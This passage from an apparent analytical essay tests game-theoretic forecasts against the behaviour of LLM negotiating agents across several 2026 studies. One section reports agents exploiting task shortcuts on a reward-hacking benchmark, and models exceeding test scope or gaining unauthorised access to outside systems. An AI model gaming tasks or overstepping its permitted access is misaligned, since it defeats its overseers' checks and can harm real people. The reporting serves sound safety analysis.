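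Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, require less knowledge of the moves. They study a single decision-maker who can explore, which sometimes reveals a new action. One of their examples is a mathematician looking for a proof, whose possible actions might be a subset of all English texts. The modeller doesn't have to list the actions but must specify how likely each exploration is to reveal a new one.

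In their example, one useful action remains undiscovered, and attempt number t finds it with probability 1/(t + 1)². The chance of still not having found it after t attempts is

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1))

The chance of missing the action is 75 per cent after one attempt, about 55 per cent after ten and just over 50 per cent after 1,000. It never falls to 50 per cent, so an endless search would still miss the action about half the time. This is true even if the decision-maker knows that the action exists and what it is worth.

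More generally, Halpern and colleagues prove that if the discovery probabilities have a finite sum, no method is guaranteed to learn to act almost optimally. If the sum is infinite, such a method exists, but it may be very slow. Drawing messages at random from the 10^500 in the bicycle sale gives a constant chance of finding any particular one, so the sum is infinite and the search eventually succeeds, but it takes about 10^500 attempts on average. A language model's search is much better directed, but nobody knows its discovery probabilities.

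### How often agents take unlisted routes

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take shortcuts that a task's designers didn't intend. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 worked on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. Every task had an honest solution, and a run counted as an exploit if the agent bypassed the intended work. Harder versions of the tasks required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts.

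| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models started from the same base and differ only in their later training, so a designer can't assume that closely related models will take the same routes. A bound estimated by sampling one set of tasks also may not hold on harder ones. Thaman's tests found no exploits by either Claude model on standard tasks, which put their exploit rates there at no more than 1.3 per cent, but Sonnet 4.5's measured rate on the harder tasks was above that. The rise isn't statistically significant for Sonnet alone, though the rates rose for all 13 models.

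The true rates may be higher, because an automatic classifier checked only for known kinds of exploit. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but by the 3/n rule, up to about 6 per cent of the unflagged runs could still have contained one. That is higher than most of these models' measured rates on standard tasks.

Closing known gaps in the test environment reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent and left the success rate almost unchanged. A developer who closes each gap after an agent finds it goes through a discovery process like Schipper's and cannot tell whether any gaps remain.

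Newer models also act in ways their designers didn't plan. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. In a September assessment, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not anticipated four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The bicycle's seller should therefore run the signing program on a system that the agent has no permission to change, since the proof assumes that the agent can't get around the program.

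## Testing predictions against what agents do

A solved game gives forecasts, such as how often the agents will reach a deal and at what price. In the example with three kinds of sales message, the equilibrium forecast was a sale in 85 per cent of negotiations at about $59. If the agents then sold at $60 on average, the model would look accurate. But someone who knew no game theory could have predicted that average exactly by guessing that two agents with limits of $40 and $80 would meet in the middle.

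A game-theoretic model therefore has predictive power only if it meets three conditions:

- The analyst fixes the model, the agents' prompts and the forecasts before seeing the play that will test them.
- The forecasts come closer to that play than a simple behavioural baseline does, such as an equal split or what people did in the same game.
- The forecasts still beat the baseline when agents may act in ways that fit none of the model's classes.

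Without the first condition, an analyst whose game has several equilibria could wait for the results and pick the equilibrium that fits. The second condition requires test cases in which the two forecasts differ. If individual prices have a standard deviation of $10, a $1 gap equals two standard errors only after about 400 sales, so the analyst would do better to change the payoffs so that the forecasts differ more. The third condition can't be tested by restricting agents to the listed moves, because that can't show whether the list was adequate. A fair test lets agents do anything and counts every deal that fits no class as a miss.

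### A supply-chain negotiation with a known equilibrium

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models in a game whose equilibrium they could compute. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units the buyer will order and what it will pay in total. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers, accompanied by free-text messages, and earn nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds.

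Each side has a discount factor, which reduces the value of the profit with each round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a profit agreed one round later counts for 90 per cent as much, and with 0.4 it counts for 40 per cent. Both agents know both factors. The side with the higher factor is more patient, and in equilibrium it gets more of the profit because it loses less by refusing an offer.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every offer is a best response given the player's beliefs, and players update those beliefs consistently with the offers they see. Feng and colleagues published the equilibrium for negotiations that the seller opens in 2015, and Liang and Xu derived it for negotiations that the buyer opens. They gave the agents every number and payoff formula in the prompts, but not the equilibrium strategies.

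The nine models were a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main block of 2,160 negotiations, each model played against a copy of itself.

| | Equilibrium | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in agreement | 100% | 98.9% |
| Share of the possible joint profit achieved | 100% | 95.4% |
| The same share after discounting for delay | 96.4% | 66.2% |
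| Rounds to agreement | 1.25 | 2.98 |

The forecast of near-universal agreement was accurate, but it is weak evidence for the equilibrium because a baseline in which agents close any deal that can benefit both of them gives the same forecast.

The equilibrium mispredicted both how long negotiations would take and what would affect their length. In equilibrium, a buyer who opens gets agreement in the first round. When the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts and a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts, so these negotiations average 1.5 rounds. The agents took 2.97 rounds when the buyer opened and 2.99 when the seller did. They also settled faster when one side was impatient, although impatience doesn't affect timing in the equilibrium.

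Opening offers help explain the delay. Buyers opened at an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, much as the equilibrium predicts. Sellers opened at an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither kind of buyer. An equilibrium seller would instead open with a contract that only the high-demand buyer accepts. Flagship models took longer than baseline models (3.25 rounds against 2.75), so greater ability did not bring the agents closer to the predicted speed.

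### Who gets the profit

Liang and Xu report the buyer's average share of the profit when one side had a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.4. They also ran 1,440 negotiations between flagship models from different providers. We can use their results to compare the equilibrium forecast with a crude baseline, an equal split. The "halfway" column gives a third forecast, midway between the two.

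| Negotiation | Equilibrium | Equal split | Halfway | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, seller more patient | 13% | 50% | 32% | 40% |
| Same model, buyer more patient | 91% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
| Different providers, seller more patient | 13% | 50% | 32% | 46% |
| Different providers, buyer more patient | 91% | 50% | 71% | 81% |

When each model played itself, the equilibrium prediction was off by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the prediction of an equal split. The equilibrium fails the second condition here, although it correctly predicts which side gains from patience, which an equal split can't do.

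In those results, the division was about halfway between the equilibrium and an equal split. Using that rule to forecast the negotiations between providers would have given an average error of 12 points, compared with 17 for the equal split and 22 for the equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore useful once some data show how far to correct it. This check covers only two of the four patience settings and was made after the results were known.

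It also concerns averages. Single negotiations are much harder to predict. Patience explains about 14 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share, and the level of demand, the choice of who opens and the model's tier together add less than 2 points. (Liang and Xu's headline figure of 90 per cent is patience's share of the small part that these four factors explain.)

The predicted equilibrium is the same whichever company trained the agents, but the company made a large difference to the results. With the same payoffs and prompts, buyers got an average of 40 per cent when both agents were OpenAI models, 50 per cent when both were Google's Gemini models and 70 per cent when both were Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen figure ranged from 53 to 91 per cent across the three tiers.

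A model's results against a copy of itself don't reliably show how it will do against other models. Gemini 3 Pro divided the profit almost equally with its own copy, but it was the strongest of the three flagships against models from other providers. As a buyer, it took 79 per cent of the profit against Qwen3-Max, while Qwen3-Max as a buyer took 61 per cent against Gemini. To forecast the price of the bicycle, an analyst would have to test the pair of models that will negotiate.

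### Contracts that lose money

In equilibrium, an agent should also never accept a contract with a negative expected profit, because it can always refuse and earn zero. We can derive this limit without calculating offers. The prompts stated this rule.

Flagship models made no money-losing contracts in 720 negotiations with copies of themselves, which puts their true rate of such contracts in that setting below about 0.4 per cent. When flagships from different providers met, three of 1,440 negotiations produced a money-losing contract, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller. The rate was 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and 19.2 per cent for baseline models. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2 per cent.

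Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers (5.1 per cent against 1.4 per cent). A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, but a buyer has to work out expected revenue when demand is uncertain. Most of the bad contracts came from buyers who agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn.

### The same negotiation without words

To find out how much the messages mattered, Liang and Xu repeated all 2,160 main negotiations without them. Agents could only make a numerical offer, accept or reject.

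| | With messages | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Rounds to agreement | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Share of the possible joint profit achieved | 95.4% | 92.8% |

Removing free text moved the agents slightly further from the equilibrium, and the differences between providers remained. Five of the nine models showed no detectable shift. Others did respond; GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against its own copy, for example, rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent without messages. Unmodelled conversation therefore does not explain most of the forecasting errors.

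The version with messages only partly tests the third condition. The agents could write anything in their messages, but a contract still consisted of a quantity and a payment, so no agent could offer other terms, such as faster delivery. The agents also had no tools.

### Warmth and dominance

*Advancing AI Negotiations* reports a competition in which 278 entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The rental and job negotiations covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on what mattered less to them.

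The organisers scored four things:

- value claimed, meaning what the agent won for itself
- value created, meaning both sides' points added together
- the other side's opinion of the negotiation
- the number of messages needed to reach a deal

The opinions came from the agents themselves, but they correlated moderately (0.54) with those of people who negotiated against the same agents.

A language model rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached deals more often in every kind of negotiation. In negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points overall but fewer in the deals they reached. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they reached. Walsh also reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to end without a deal.

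These findings fit together because an agent that failed to agree on a rental or a job got only 500 points out of a possible 3,500. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 95 per cent of the time and averages 1,800 points when it does, while a dominant one reaches a deal 80 per cent of the time and averages 2,000. The warm agent earns 0.95 × 1,800 + 0.05 × 500 = 1,735 points per negotiation and the dominant one 1,700. (The deal rates and averages here are invented.)

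Standard bargaining models leave out warmth, so they predict that an optimising agent will take a deal that beats its best alternative, however rude the other side has been. But MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from an entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was prompted to use ruthless tactics. An entry called "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport first and then using what it had learned to get the best terms.

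The competition doesn't prove that tone caused these results. Entrants chose their own prompts, and a prompt that asks for warmth may also lead an agent to make more generous offers. Generous offers would also produce more deals on worse terms, which an ordinary bargaining model can explain. To separate the effect of tone from that of generosity, an experimenter would have to fix the offers and vary only the words around them. Walsh also quotes Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, a factor that bargaining models do include.

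The overall winner, "NegoMate", is harder to fit into such a model. Its prompt told the agent to work through its goals, the value of each issue and its walk-away point before negotiating. This gave the agent no new moves or facts. In an equilibrium model, every player already makes the best use of what it knows, so an instruction to prepare should have no effect.

These results all come from GPT-4o-mini, the model that accepted money-losing contracts most often in the supply-chain study. A stronger model may prepare without being told to, and may be less likely to give up a good deal because of the other side's manners.

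### Two actions and complete information

Very small games provide a control. If the equilibrium forecast fails when each player has only two actions, the cause can't be an action the analyst left out.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) used a version of matching pennies in which one of Row's prizes is k times a base amount. The table gives the prizes as multiples of that amount, with Row's prize first.

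| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row: bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays top with probability p, Column expects 2 − p from left and 1 + p from right. These are equal only at p = ½, so Row must play top half the time whatever k is. Row is indifferent only if Column plays left with probability 1/k. Raising Row's prize, k, should therefore change Column's behaviour but not Row's.

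Foster tested six models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models. With k = 8 and reasoning switched on, they chose top as Row in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. The equilibrium forecast of 50 per cent was at least 45 percentage points too low. Two simple baselines did far better. If Row assumes Column is equally likely to go left or right, top earns 4.5 on average and bottom 1.5, so Row should always play top. The other baseline is an experiment that Goeree and Holt published in 2001, in which people with the same relative payoffs chose top 96 per cent of the time.

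Playing top can be the better choice. When k was 8, GPT-6 Luna, playing as Column, chose left 23.1 per cent of the time, well above the equilibrium figure of 12.5 per cent. Against such an opponent, top earns about 2.6 and bottom about 1.8. But a Column player who expects top can always choose right and earn 2 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1.5.

When k was 2, the models playing Row chose top about half the time, as the equilibrium predicts, but only because Foster had listed each action first equally often. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies, and the other models did nearly the same. An analyst who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the models were randomising correctly.

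The models often identified the equilibrium. In all 48 replies that Foster read from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku, the model computed the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, but that it had to pick one action.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number. In a separate task, the prompt stated the probability with which to choose each action. The models missed these probabilities by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points without the tool and 0.9 to 3.0 with it. The tool therefore let all six models carry out a mixture they were given.

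In the game, the models had to choose the mixture themselves, and the tool helped less. Haiku used it in nearly every decision and Luna in most, and Foster found that an opponent who tried to exploit either model made no statistically significant gain. Against the other four, an opponent could still gain about 4 to 14 per cent of its equilibrium payoff. Gemma 4 called the tool in only 7 per cent of its decisions when k was 4 or 8.

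### Computing an equilibrium from a table

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can find an equilibrium when it has the complete payoff table. They generated random zero-sum games with no names or stories and asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, for both players' mixed strategies. An answer counted as a success if its exploitability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.1. The model had four attempts at each game, and only the best counted.

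| Method | 2 × 2 games | 3 × 3 games | 5 × 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Each player picks the action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |
| Linear program | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same model did well on textbook games such as the prisoner's dilemma, so its good results there came from recognising the game. A simple rule with no randomisation beat the untrained model at every game size. Training helped even on games larger than those the model had practised on, but its first-attempt success rate on 5 × 5 games was only 33 per cent.

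The size of the table mattered less than how much of it was relevant. When Nie and colleagues hid 3 × 3 games inside 12 × 12 tables by adding actions that are never worth playing, the trained model succeeded 95 per cent of the time, but it nearly always failed on full 12 × 12 games. This gives mild support to the hope that a small model may be able to stand in for a very large game.

Some failures may have come from badly formatted answers. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8 per cent of the time under the same rules. Today's strongest models would probably do much better than either, and an agent that can run code could pass the table to a linear program. Still, the study shows that an analyst can't assume an agent will play an equilibrium just because it has all the information needed to compute one.

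Even the format of the prompt can decide whether play looks like equilibrium. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had agents repeatedly choose routes through a small road network, where each driver slows the others down. People who play this game repeatedly come close to its equilibrium. The researchers described the history of play to the agents in eight ways. Agents came closer to equilibrium when the prompt

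- summarised past rounds instead of reproducing the whole conversation,
- stated how much better the best route would have been instead of only what the agent earned, and
- left out the other drivers' choices.

If an analyst tried all eight formats and reported the best one, its good fit would not be evidence of predictive power. The analyst therefore also has to fix the prompt format in advance.

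### Why missing actions are not the only cause

Free-text agents have an open-ended action space, so a forecast about them can fail because they did something the model left out. It can also fail because the agents want something other than the payoffs in the model, don't find their best responses, or can't carry out a mixed strategy they have chosen. Errors were still large in the number-only negotiations and the small games, where agents couldn't take actions outside the model.

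Adding more classes can't correct errors of this kind. For example, Zhang and colleagues' more detailed description of opponents raised an agent's live scores by only 2.5 percentile points in bargaining and 1.9 in negotiation, and both confidence intervals include zero.

Actions missing from the game-theoretic model may still add errors. The developer of the bicycle agent can estimate how much by extending the earlier comparison of negotiations with and without text, adding a stage in which the same language models can also use tools and propose any terms. If the forecast is already less accurate than predicting an equal split when the agents exchange only prices, the developer should correct the assumptions about behaviour before refining the message classes. If the forecast is more accurate than an equal split with prices alone but less accurate in the added stage, the game-theoretic model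 probably omits something the agents can now say or do.

### What a real market adds

Project Deal shows what agents do when nobody limits the terms. It can't test an equilibrium forecast, because nobody computed one. Doing so would have required knowing what every item was really worth to each of the 69 owners.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus users completed about two more deals each, and because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the model made the difference. The supply-chain study found a similar advantage between two OpenAI models, where the stronger one took more of the profit both as buyer and as seller. This pattern did not hold across providers, since the highly capable Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller.

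In Project Deal, Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63, but these averages cover different items. Comparing sales of the same item is sounder and gives smaller differences, about $2.50 on both the selling and buying sides.

The owners rather than the researchers decided how aggressive their agents should be. The lack of a detectable effect from those instructions is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between models, and it doesn't contradict the competition's finding about dominance. The competition was about a thousand times larger than any one run of the market, used a different model, and didn't let agents switch to another trading partner.

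User satisfaction would have been a poor measure of the agents' success. Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06, even though Haiku's users got worse prices.

The market also produced several trades that a forecaster would have missed, for different reasons. The free day with a dog was an action the forecaster would not have listed. Another agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The forecaster would have listed buying a snowboard, but the agent didn't know that a second one was worth much less to him. A third agent had an unusual goal. Its owner had said it could buy itself something, so it spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself. Anthropic describes these cases but doesn't count them, so they show that such trades happen but not how often. Researchers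 could publish a list of expected trades before a future experiment and then report the share of deals that fell outside it.

### Directions and amounts

In these studies, equilibrium models were best at predicting which way an outcome would move, what agents would refuse, and whether they would agree. They were bad at predicting how long agreement would take and how the gains would be divided, and they made no predictions about the effects of wording.

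The successful forecasts require weaker assumptions. Agents can avoid losses if each one only checks that a contract won't leave it with a negative payoff. The more patient side can get a larger share if agents only respond to patience in the right direction. To forecast an exact division or the number of rounds, the analyst has to assume that each agent works out the whole game and expects the other to do the same.

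Predictions about the direction of an effect can also fail. In matching pennies, Row's choices changed with Row's own prize, although the equilibrium predicts no change. In the supply-chain game, buyers with high demand sometimes pretended that demand was low, as the equilibrium predicts, but they did so least when buyers were impatient, which is when the equilibrium predicts they should do it most. Although patience raised the buyer's share on average, five of the nine models earned more as buyers when their prompts understated their owners' patience.

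The bicycle seller could reasonably use an equilibrium model to predict that a higher minimum price will mean fewer sales. The seller would need trial negotiations between the same two language models, with the same prompts, to predict how many fewer.
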